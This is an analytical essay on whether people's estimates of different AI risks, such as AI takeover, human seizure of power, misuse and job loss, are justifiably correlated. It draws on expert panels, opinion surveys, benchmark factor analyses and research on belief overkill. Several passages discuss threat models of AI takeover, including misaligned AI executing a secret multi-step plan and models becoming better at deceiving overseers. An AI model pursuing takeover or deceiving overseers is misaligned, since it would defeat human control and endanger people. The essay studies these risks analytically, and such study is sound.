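The study suggests that a single shared premise is unlikely to explain pessimism about extinction, jobs and AI companions. Guests who disagreed about extinction or jobs differed mainly in their forecasts and their views about cause and effect. Disagreements about AI companions depended more on values and definitions, such as whether a friendship with a chatbot counts as genuine connection. Someone who changed their mind about how quickly AI will improve would have good reason to revise their view of extinction risk, but not their view of what counts as friendship.

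### What a panel's average hides

The most alarming figures come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They consulted 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method. Participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

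The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as before. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for power centralisation. The panel still gave all 24 a chance above 5% if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

It is tempting to read this as 272 people who each rate nearly everything high. But an average can't show that, as three imaginary panels of 100 experts demonstrate:

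| Panel | Estimates for takeover and misuse | Average for each risk | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | All give 10% and 10% | 10% | Undefined, since nobody differs |
| Gloomy and cheerful camps | 50 give 19% to both, 50 give 1% to both | 10% | +1 |
| Each expert has one main fear | 50 give 19% and 1%, 50 give 1% and 19% | 10% | −1 |

The study's design makes the bottom row a serious possibility. Experts estimated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own subject. An expert on disinformation and an expert on bioweapons could each have given a high estimate for their own field while thinking the other's fears were overblown.

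Only one question went to all the experts, and it asked them to name the three risks that concerned them most. Their choices varied widely. The most common, weapons and cyberattacks, was named by 26.8% of experts, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if everyone chose at random. However, because experts could choose only three of the 24 risks, this question could not show whether anyone was equally afraid of them all.

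The panel's figures don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If eighteen risks each had a 10% chance of happening, that chance would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they all referred to the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this probability, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

### When two questions cover the same event

Some of the 24 categories overlap, so a respondent's estimates can rise and fall together without any error. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm that AI's abilities make possible, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs in both. An expert who came to think such weapons more likely would be right to raise both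 estimates. A researcher who treated the two categories as separate dangers would find a positive correlation and might wrongly attribute it to general pessimism about AI.

The study's vague definition of catastrophe is also a problem. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did similarly grave damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage, so one expert may have pictured an expensive computer failure while another pictured a world dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent. People who read "catastrophe" loosely will give higher probabilities to every item than people who read it strictly, so estimates for different items will correlate even if everyone expects the same future.

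The same ambiguity makes it misleading to compare the panel's 10% with the sceptics' 0.12%. The smaller figure covers a longer period but a far more extreme outcome.

### Public concern and habits of answering

Responses about different AI risks rise and fall together more consistently in surveys of the public than in surveys of experts, but the public surveys usually measure how worried people are rather than what they think will happen. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 to rate their concern about eight possibilities from 1 to 7. These included faked photographs in an election, telephone scams, biased policing, the loss of a satisfying job, and kindergarten children who prefer robot kittens to other children.

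The eight answers formed a scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha, a common measure of how well a set of questions hangs together, depends on the number of questions *k* and the average correlation *r* between them. If all the answers vary equally, then

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With eight questions, an alpha of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between questions. Worries clearly tend to go together, but less strongly than a reader might assume from the 0.87. The same average correlation would give an alpha of only 0.63 with two questions and 0.94 with twenty, so a long enough list can have a very high alpha even if people often answer its items differently.

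People distinguished between the items. Almost 40% were extremely concerned about election fakes, while fewer than 30% were at least very concerned about robots caring for the elderly. None of the eight items makes another less likely, so it is consistent to worry about all of them.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) examined the pattern in more detail, using answers from 5,255 American adults to a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024. Six questions covered particular concerns, such as job losses and the misuse of personal information, and three covered excitement, trust and regulation. The paper used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups and estimates how likely each group's members are to give each answer.

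It found four groups. For 29% of people, the most likely answer to all six concerns was "extremely concerned", for 43% it was "very concerned", and for 17.5% it was "somewhat concerned". The remaining 11%, who were generally the least worried, had no single typical answer.

This is the closest any of these surveys comes to showing people who rate everything alike, but the groups are less uniform than they sound. Members of the largest group had only about a one in two chance of answering "very concerned" to each question. If their six answers were independent, as the method assumes, only about 2% of them would have answered "very concerned" to all six.

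Even within a group, answers to the six concern questions remained correlated with each other. Rafe and colleagues point out that these questions shared a five-point scale. Some people like extreme answers and others avoid them, and these habits affect every question that uses the same scale.

Some people habitually give higher answers than others, which can hide a real trade-off. Suppose people's true worries about AI takeover and about a human coup have a correlation of −0.5, and each person's habit raises or lowers both answers by the same amount. If this habit is unrelated to the worries and varies across people as much as each worry does, the correlation between the answers will be +0.25. People who fear one danger more would then seem to fear the other more too, though they actually tend to fear it less.

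The obvious correction, subtracting each person's average answer, forces negative correlations because it gives the answers a fixed total, as in the survey by Clarke and colleagues. The corrected correlation is always −1 with two questions, and it is −0.2 between any two of six unrelated questions with equal variance.

A better check is to ask about something that has nothing to do with AI. The Pew survey also asked about traffic, and the most alarmed group rated speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as worse problems in their communities than the other groups did. On phone use, the gap between the most alarmed and least worried groups was about a quarter of a point on a three-point scale. A shared belief about AI can't easily explain this, but a habit of giving strong answers or a generally anxious outlook can. Rafe and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people's broad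 worldviews shape how they see risks of every kind.

One survey result does not fit any simple version of these explanations. Asked whether AI or humans would drive better, the "somewhat concerned" group favoured human drivers most, ahead of the most alarmed group. People who were extremely worried about AI in general could still judge its driving on other grounds.

Even when a survey asks for probabilities, people's habits with numbers can make their answers correlate. People who think in whole percentages may never go below 1% for anything, while people who think in lottery odds may write one in a million several times in a row. A comment under the announcement of the 2022 tournament describes a public survey in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had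 surprised the staff, but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants.

An experiment avoids some of these difficulties, because people who habitually answer in a certain way should be equally common in each randomly assigned group. This strengthens Hoes and Gilardi's finding that warnings about extinction did not reduce concern about present harms. But their experiment provides little evidence about whether people's beliefs are consistent. Biased hiring software doesn't make extinction less likely, so participants had no logical reason to worry less about one when they worried more about the other.

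### Believing both, or rejecting both

Psychologists have argued over a similar correlation between beliefs that plainly contradict each other. In 2012, Wood and colleagues found that the more strongly people believed Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more strongly they believed she had been murdered. The study became famous as evidence that people who distrust the authorities will accept incompatible theories.

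In 2023 van Prooijen and colleagues offered another explanation. Most people think Diana died in an accident, so they reject both theories, and that alone produces a positive correlation. Among people who doubted the official accounts of such events, the correlations were inconsistent and negative overall.

Suppose 100 people rate their agreement with two contradictory theories about a death, that it was murder and that it was faked, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Sixty strongly reject both, answering 1 to each. Twenty lean towards murder and answer 5 and 3, and twenty lean towards a faked death and answer 3 and 5. Nobody accepts both theories, yet the correlation across all 100 people is +0.69. Among the forty who lean towards one of the theories, it is −1.

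If the two theories were an AI takeover and a human dictatorship, the sixty would be people who think AI will never be powerful enough for either. They could produce a positive correlation even if everyone who takes the subject seriously lowers their estimate of one risk when they raise the other. The correlation would then reflect a disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

If a researcher removes the people who reject everything, unrelated beliefs can appear negatively correlated. Suppose half of all people fear takeover, half fear dictatorship, and the two fears are unrelated. A quarter of people then fear neither. Among the rest, the correlation is −0.5, because anyone who doesn't fear takeover must fear dictatorship. Van Prooijen and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing people according to a separate question, whether they believed the official account. Researchers could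 do the same for AI by first asking respondents how capable they expect AI to become, then comparing risk estimates among people who gave similar answers.

### Has anyone tested the five pairs?

None of these studies reports a direct test of any of the five pairs. Such a test would require asking the same people for both estimates, defining the outcomes so they don't overlap, and checking whether one estimate falls when the other rises.

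Heninger did a quicker check in 2022, looking at a few randomly chosen pairs of answers from a survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, the group that published the essay. Judged by eye, the answers did not look correlated. One pair compared the chance of losing control of AI and going extinct with the chance of human-level AI within ten years. The other two compared the arrival of human-level AI with how fast technology or AI itself would improve afterwards. These questions concern timing and takeoff rather than two risks that might displace each other. The respondents were not safety researchers, so Heninger doubted that the result revealed much about the people whose beliefs had prompted the essay. It was also unclear whether the answers showed no pattern because respondents had thought about each question separately or because they had hardly thought about them at all.

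Heninger also proposed a better test, using climate change as the example. The test would ask people several ominous-sounding questions that have little to do with each other, such as how much warming would weaken the Asian monsoon and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If the answers still correlate, a general sense of doom is a plausible reason. For AI, it would help to include pairs of questions where a gloomy answer to one should make a gloomy answer to the other less likely, as in the five pairs.

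Saeri and colleagues' public data come closest to allowing a test of the pair that depends on alignment. Under business as usual, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at about 17% for misalignment and 18% for power centralisation. With pragmatic mitigations, these estimates fell to about 9% and 11%. If better alignment had been the only mitigation, the argument about obedient AI would imply that the second figure should fall less than the first, or even rise. But the scenario did not specify the mitigations, and experts who imagined tougher competition law as well as safer models had good reason to lower both estimates. The power centralisation category also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is very different from a coup.

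The study is less useful for the other pairs. It has a single category for risks from interactions among AI systems, so it can't distinguish conflict from collusion, and it included no questions about takeoff speed or what AI learns from human data.

A researcher could still check whether, among the experts who rated both misalignment and power centralisation, those who expected the largest fall in one expected the smallest fall in the other. Because this comparison would use the change between two of each person's own answers, it would largely remove the effect of their habit of giving high or low numbers. The main obstacle is the small sample. If 100 of the 272 experts had rated each risk, and expertise in one were unrelated to expertise in the other, only about 37 would have rated both. With so few people, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.3 in either direction to be distinguishable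 from chance.

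## Can disagreement about AI capability justify bundled estimates?

If a survey found that people who fear AI takeover also tend to fear a human seizure of power, they could all still be reasoning well, because both dangers require very capable AI. An AI that can't run a warehouse unsupervised can't seize a country for itself or for a general. An AI that could defeat an army might do so for its own ends or on a general's orders. Someone who doubts that anybody will build such a system should estimate both risks as low, while someone who expects it soon can estimate both as high. They can still agree that an obedient AI would make takeover less likely and a coup more likely.

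When people disagree about how capable AI will become, their views on capability influence both risk estimates. People who expect AI to stay weak have little reason to fear either risk.

Some AI risks don't grow with capability. A sepsis alarm that does no better than guessing endangers patients because it is weak, so a person who expects AI to stay unreliable has no reason to worry less about faulty medical tools. Disagreement about capability can justify bundling estimates of dangers that only a powerful system could create.

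### The best case for high estimates

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, derives a list of dangers from one assumption about capability. He imagines AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027.

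The country might be hostile and try to dominate everyone else. If it followed instructions, terrorists might hire some of its citizens, or a dictator or a company might use it to take over the world. Even if it were peaceful, it could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change could itself be destabilising. An adviser who doesn't know whether the country is hostile or obedient has good reason to prepare for both.

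Competition makes several of these outcomes more likely. A company that delays a model to improve its safety, or spends heavily to prevent its theft, bears the cost itself while everybody shares the benefit. Saeri and colleagues make this argument, and their experts mentioned race pressures and first-mover advantages as factors behind the most severe risks. A hurried company may miss signs that its model is misaligned, and it may also neglect the controls that would stop its own executives from misusing the model.

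Weak institutions would make either kind of disaster harder to stop. Aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, but Saeri and colleagues describe comparable mechanisms for AI as nascent or absent. A government that can't inspect an AI company's systems is unlikely to detect either a model with goals of its own or one secretly loyal to the company's chief executive.

As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance of very capable AI and a 50% chance that it would be aligned with its operators. They also think that misaligned AI would take over 60% of the time, and that people would use aligned AI to seize power 60% of the time. They would then give each disaster a 27% chance. On this reasoning, neither estimate could exceed 50%, even if very capable AI were certain and always led to one of the two disasters.

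Accepting the premise about capability doesn't commit anyone to high risk estimates. Amodei thinks very capable AI is likely within a few years, but denies that general arguments show that takeover is inevitable or even probable. He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

### The best case for low estimates

A person can reach low estimates for both risks by doubting that AI will become very capable, that organisations will adopt it quickly, or that safeguards will fail. Suppose someone gives very capable AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2050. If it arrives, they think it has a 40% chance of getting enough access to important systems to do drastic harm by that date, and if it gets that access, they think safeguards have a 20% chance of failing. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of AI takeover and a human seizure of power combined, whether or not the AI is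 aligned.

One safeguard can also work against many dangers. Saeri and colleagues note that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so protecting that model from theft or filtering its output could reduce all three. Their panel estimated that even modest, pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers.

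The multiplication is valid only if each later number assumes that the earlier events have happened. A very capable system might persuade organisations to adopt it sooner, and might get past safeguards that work well on today's models. If the person raised the 40% to 80% and the 20% to 60% to account for this, the total would be 14.4%, six times as high, with the chance of very capable AI still at 30%.

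Two groups who disagree sharply about AI have described how much of their dispute depends on capability. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in late 2025, they agree that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and cheaper. They also agree that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

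Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The results of 2026 have already exceeded that forecast, at least in mathematics, so both sides have reason to raise their estimates of AI capability.

However, agreeing about capability wouldn't end their dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can manage AI partly through controls that don't depend on alignment. *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it would still give takeover a higher probability.

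### How much disagreement is enough?

The earlier model of takeover and human seizure of power can show when disagreement about capability produces bundling. Let c be a person's probability that very capable AI exists by some date, and a their probability that it has operator alignment. As before, t is the chance of takeover if the AI is misaligned, and s is the chance that people use it to seize power if it is aligned. Then:

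- risk of AI takeover = c × (1 − a) × t
- risk of a human seizure of power = c × a × s

Suppose that everyone agrees about t and s, and that people's views on capability are independent of their views on alignment. Let m be the average value of a. The average product of the two estimates is ts × E(c²) × [m(1 − m) − Var(a)], where E(c²) is the average of c² and Var is the variance, a measure of how much people disagree. Subtracting the product of the two average estimates gives the covariance across people:

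ts × [Var(c) × m(1 − m) − E(c²) × Var(a)]

Disagreement about capability therefore raises the correlation between the two estimates, and disagreement about alignment lowers it. The table shows two imaginary populations, with t at 50% and s at 20%. In both, half the people put alignment at 0.3 and half at 0.7, whatever they think about capability.

| Population | Very capable AI (c) | Alignment (a) | AI takeover | Human seizure |
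|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided about capability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| | 0.9 | 0.3 | 31.5% | 5.4% |
| | 0.9 | 0.7 | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| Nearly agreed about capability | 0.8 | 0.3 | 28% | 4.8% |
| | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12% | 11.2% |
| | 1.0 | 0.3 | 35% | 6% |
| | 1.0 | 0.7 | 15% | 14% |

In the divided population, Var(c) is 0.16 and E(c²) is 0.41, so the bracket is 0.16 × 0.25 − 0.41 × 0.04 = +0.0236 and the correlation between the two estimates is +0.42. In the other population, Var(c) is 0.01 and E(c²) is 0.82, so the bracket is −0.0303 and the correlation is −0.86. Everyone in both populations is consistent and would make the same trade-off on hearing news about alignment.

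This kind of bundling should weaken as people come to agree that very capable AI is likely, and the correlation may become negative well before they fully agree. If the sceptics in the divided population raised their estimate of c from 0.1 to 0.5 and nobody else changed their mind, the correlation would be −0.36.

The correlation depends on the ratio between people's estimates of capability. If views on alignment are split as in the table and people are divided equally between two values of c, the correlation is positive only when the higher value is more than about two and a half times the lower. A population split between 1% and 9% therefore has the same correlation, +0.42, as one split between 10% and 90%. Everyone in the first population considers very capable AI unlikely, and they might say they agree, but their risk estimates would still be bundled.

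The assumption of independence may be wrong, since people who expect extremely capable AI may also expect it to be harder to align. In these two examples, the correlation would have the same direction even if everyone with the higher value of c had the lower value of a.

### Is capability one thing?

The model treats capability as a single quantity, but AI could become very good at designing viruses while remaining poor at running a secret campaign for months. People would then have less reason to raise their estimates for misuse and takeover together.

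Researchers have looked for a general ability by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks. A common method is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If it accounts for most of the variation, models that do well on one test generally do well on the others.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reported an early result. Across 77 models that had only been pretrained, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three accounted for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the three components as general ability, reasoning and programming.

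Newer models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard and found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation among the 96 model versions with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

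The figure depends on the choice of tests and models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after the release of Gemini 3, found that the first component explained only about half of the variation in a broader set of benchmarks. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found a figure of 55.2% for twelve tests of how well models understand the physical world. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an older analysis of 29 models in which the largest of three factors accounted for 33% of the variation shared by the tests.

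Part of the general factor exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to rule out no reduction. Someone choosing between two current models should discount this shared trend. But the trend is useful to a forecaster, because it suggests that someone who expects much better AI mathematicians by 2040 should also expect better AI programmers and negotiators.

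A single number still doesn't capture all the differences in AI capability. Zhu took four economic benchmarks, which test professional work and the use of software tools, and predicted the scores on each from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and a set of three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors improved predictions with the linear methods that predicted best, but not with methods based on decision trees.

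The cause of the general factor matters more for risk estimates than its exact size. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on every task, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same either way. Anthropic's Claude models score highly on a small second component, which reflects strength at agent tasks and weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent explanation, and suggests that developers' heavy investment in specialised training data might be stronger. But developers could invest this way even if skills carry over well from one kind of task to another.

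If the deep explanation is right, a developer that makes a model better at science will probably also make it better at deceiving its overseers. If the contingent explanation is right, the developer might be able to make the model better at science without making it better at deception. Someone who accepts the contingent explanation therefore has less reason to give every risk from capable AI a high estimate, unless they think developers will build the dangerous abilities anyway.

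### Uneven abilities and different dangers

Even a strong general factor doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything. Two abilities can improve together from model to model while one is far above human level and the other far below it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get a question and its close variants right every time. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It still shows that models able to make advances in mathematics can be unreliable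 at simple tasks.

An AI's unreliability should lower the risk of takeover more than the risk of misuse. Suppose a secret plan has 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake would expose the plan, it succeeds only about 37% of the time. A criminal who uses the same AI to break into computers can notice a failed attempt and try again. Someone who expects AI to be brilliant but erratic can therefore give misuse a high estimate and takeover a low one without contradiction.

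*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes intelligence from autonomy (the ability to act independently) and generality (the range of things a system can do). A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be intelligent and autonomous, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it could only drive. A system that knew a great deal about viruses but could only answer questions would be little threat by itself, though a terrorist could supply the missing autonomy.

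Different dangers become possible at different levels of capability. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to help a small group make a pathogen, but a 10% chance that it will be able to defeat every government. They would have good reason to worry much more about terrorism than about takeover. Disagreement about capability can still make the two estimates correlate across people, but less strongly than if both dangers became possible at the same level.

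### When people already agree about capability

If people have the same expectations about AI capability, something else must explain any positive correlation between their two estimates. In the model, if everyone gives the same value of c and agrees about t and s, the estimates have a correlation of −1 as long as people disagree about alignment.

Disagreement about capability also can't explain every large gap between pessimists and optimists. The sceptics and concerned experts the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023 both expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed sharply about the risk of catastrophe. They may have disagreed about whether such AI could overpower humanity, which would take more capability than doing most jobs well. If not, they must have disagreed about what very capable AI would do or how well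 people could restrain it.

Views about institutions are another possible common cause. Suppose everyone agrees about capability, but one group thinks the chance that governments would fail to stop an attempt to seize power, whether by people or by AI, is three times as high as another group thinks. In the model, this multiplies both t and s by three, which has the same effect on the two estimates as multiplying c by three. If these people otherwise disagreed only about alignment, and were split on it as in the table, their estimates would still be positively correlated.

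Pessimism about institutions is therefore a legitimate reason for bundling, but only for someone who has a reason to apply it to both risks. Courts and armies that are good at stopping human plotters might be helpless against an AI system. People who expect AI to be transformative but slow to spread, the missing quadrant in Kapoor and colleagues, might also expect institutions to have time to improve.

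### A survey that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same people twice for the probabilities of AI takeover and of a human seizure of power by 2060, with the two outcomes defined so that they don't overlap. The second time, people would assume that by 2040 AI can do the work of any top professional for a month without supervision, which removes disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive. In the imaginary population split between 0.1 and 0.9, the correlation would change from +0.42 to −1. Real people also disagree about t and s, so the change would be smaller, but the correlation should still fall clearly if disagreement about capability explains the bundling.

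The assumption about AI capability has to be specific, unlike the pragmatic mitigations scenario in the study by Saeri and colleagues. If researchers asked respondents only to "suppose AI becomes very capable", a sceptic might picture a limited research assistant, while a pessimist might picture a superintelligence. This would bring back the disagreement that the question was meant to remove.

If researchers instead compared people with similar expectations about capability, the highest probability in each group would have to be a small multiple of the lowest, as in 1% to 2% or 40% to 80%. A group for everyone below 10% would include people at 1% and at 9%, whose estimates could be as bundled as those of the whole population. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group to distinguish a correlation of −0.2 from chance.

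Dividing each person's two risk estimates by their capability estimate could create a positive correlation where none existed, if enough of the capability estimates contained large errors. For example, if somebody wrote 5% for capability when they meant 50%, both results would be ten times too high.

If a positive correlation remained after these precautions, the survey could ask how likely governments would be to stop people who tried to seize power, and how likely they would be to stop an AI that tried. Comparing respondents who also agreed on these questions would show whether their views of institutions explained the correlation.

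## How much of the bundling could come from bias?

Among people with similar views of AI capability and institutions, those who fear AI takeover might still tend to fear a human coup. One possible reason is that people form an overall opinion of AI and then adjust their other beliefs to fit it. Psychologists have studied this tendency in politics and in attitudes to other technologies, and their results give a rough idea of how much correlation it could create.

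### Belief overkill

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the pattern in 1976, using the debate over a nuclear test ban treaty. Supporters of the ban believed that testing endangered people's health, would not improve weapons much, and increased international tension. Opponents usually believed the opposite on all three points. But how much fallout harms people doesn't depend on whether the test led to a better weapon. Jervis called this pattern "belief overkill". *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (Baron, 2009) defines it as the tendency to bring all arguments into line with a favoured conclusion. A supporter of the ban who thought the tests had great military value would face an unpleasant trade-off, and could avoid it by deciding that the tests had little military value.

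Even this could have arisen without bias. Someone who distrusted the officials in charge of the tests might have doubted both their assurances about fallout and their claims about military value.

Baron looked for belief overkill in surveys of American voters. In 1972, opposition to abortion was almost uncorrelated with support for the Republican Party (−0.05), but by 2004 the correlation was 0.19. Over the same period, the correlation between opposing abortion and opposing government guarantees of jobs rose from −0.03 to 0.12. Baron suggests that opponents of abortion moved to the Republicans and then adopted the party's economic views.

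The correlation between abortion and jobs is the better evidence for this. If people had only moved to the party that already suited them, their views on abortion would have predicted their party better, but not their views on jobs. However, the two surveys had different respondents, so younger voters with different combinations of views may have replaced older ones. The correlation is also small, at 0.12. One view accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the other, although unreliable answers to single questions make correlations look weaker than they are.

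Baron also ran an experiment in which 171 people compared pairs of invented candidates. One candidate in each pair took the conservative side on a moral issue, such as abortion, and the liberal side on another issue, such as taxes on high incomes. The other candidate did the reverse. Participants said which candidate they preferred overall and which was better on each issue. Every issue appeared on six pages, paired with a different issue each time, so Baron could work out a participant's usual view of abortion from five pages and check whether it affected their judgement of the tax policy on the sixth.

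The moral issue did shift participants' judgements of the other issue, but only slightly. For each point on a five-point scale by which the moral issue favoured a candidate, the judgement of the other issue shifted by 0.094 of a point towards the same candidate. The other issue shifted judgements of the moral one by only 0.011 of a point. Participants sometimes reversed their usual judgement of a position, for example by counting it in a candidate's favour when they usually counted it against. When they strongly favoured a candidate, 83% of these reversals helped that candidate, but reversals of any kind occurred in less than 6% of cases.

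Baron designed the pairs so that the two issues would often favour different candidates, but participants reported such a conflict only a third of the time. A quarter of them reported one on 7% of pages or fewer, and another quarter on 56% or more. Those who rarely reported a conflict showed more belief overkill, at least when Baron controlled for how quickly they answered.

If two AI risk estimates were otherwise unrelated and varied equally across people, influences of the size Baron found would produce a correlation of about 0.10. If careful reasoning gave the estimates a correlation of −0.5, the same influences would only weaken it to about −0.42. The eight worries in the survey by Palm and colleagues had an average correlation of about 0.46. But Baron's participants knew nothing about the candidates beyond two positions and had no reason to care who won. People who have argued about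 AI for ten years have had much more time to make their beliefs fit together.

### How feelings affect judgements of risk

Some of the bundling may come from feelings. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge a technology's risks and benefits by how they feel about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. In reality, risks and benefits tend to be positively correlated, because societies usually ban things that are dangerous and useless. But people who think a technology is risky tend to think it has few benefits.

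In one experiment, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, then rated them again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risks from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text had not mentioned any. Texts about a technology's large benefits also lowered ratings of its risks.

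The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the attempts. In 45% of those cases, the other rating moved as the researchers had predicted. In 23% it moved the opposite way, and in the rest it stayed the same.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Texts about large benefits lowered ratings of risk by an average of 0.62 points, but texts about small benefits did not raise them. The other results matched the original. Efendic and colleagues stress that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. A participant might instead have reasoned that an industry with a good safety record is probably well run, and so probably useful.

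Finucane and colleagues also tested whether time pressure changes the effect. They asked 54 students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, and gave about half of them only five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between the risk and benefit ratings of the same item was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among those with no time limit.

So for people who took their time, this effect was about as small as the one Baron found. It could be larger in opinion polls, where people often answer in seconds, than among forecasters who spend weeks on a question. That would help explain why the public's worries about AI correlate more consistently than experts' estimates do, although the polls also differ in asking about concern rather than probability.

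### A general factor of doom

Heninger suspects that something similar happens with predictions. People may first decide how bad the future looks, perhaps after thinking hard about one question or because of their temperament. This general factor of doom may then determine their answers to more specific questions. Heninger thinks people should instead answer each question separately, combine the answers into several possible futures, and only then estimate the chance of disaster.

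The idea resembles the halo effect, in which one good quality makes everything about a person or a brand seem good. It also resembles mood affiliation, in which people respond to the mood of an argument instead of its content. But Heninger thinks the general factor of doom is less emotional than these, because people defend their views of AI with detailed arguments. Each of the futures they describe is plausible, but given how much people disagree, Heninger would be surprised if the few that get most of the attention were each gloomy or cheerful on nearly every question.

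Heninger admits there is no good evidence for this. Besides the quick check of survey answers described earlier, the essay cites one graph of people's answers to two questions about AI. The answers seem correlated, with most people near one extreme or the other, but the graph came with a warning that it was full of "huge outrageous errors". Even an accurate graph couldn't establish a general factor, since there might be a good reason for those two answers to be correlated.

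The hypothesis requires the general factor to be strong. If each person's sense of doom adds the same amount to all their worries, its variance across people would have to be about 85% of the variance each worry would have without it to produce a correlation of 0.46 between otherwise unrelated worries. If careful reasoning gave two worries a correlation of −0.5, adding a sense of doom with half the variance of each worry would be enough to raise the correlation to zero.

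### How one-sided packages form

Public debate can make beliefs look more bundled than they are. Suppose 100 people consider whether AI takeover is likely and whether a human coup is likely, and 25 of them give each of the four possible combinations of answers, so the two answers are uncorrelated. If 60% of those who give the same answer to both questions speak in public, but only 20% of the others do, the audience will hear from 30 people whose answers match and 10 whose answers differ. The correlation among the speakers is +0.5, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

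*What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (Joshi, 2020) cites a 2014 Pew Research Center report, which found that Americans with consistently liberal or consistently conservative views were much more likely to vote and donate to campaigns than those with mixed views. This doesn't show that people with mixed views about AI speak less, but they may have similar reasons to keep quiet, since neither side will welcome everything they think.

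Advocates also choose their points to suit their conclusion. A campaigner who wants to halt AI development can use takeover, terrorism and unemployment as arguments, but gains nothing by adding that success at alignment would make takeover less likely. Someone who wants faster development likewise has reason not to mention that obedient AI would be useful to a dictator. Baron suggests that some people expect one-sided arguments to impress an audience most, but thinks they may be wrong, because many listeners are more easily persuaded by a speaker who acknowledges opposing arguments. Readers who learn about AI mainly from advocates can pick up a whole package of beliefs without feeling strongly about AI.

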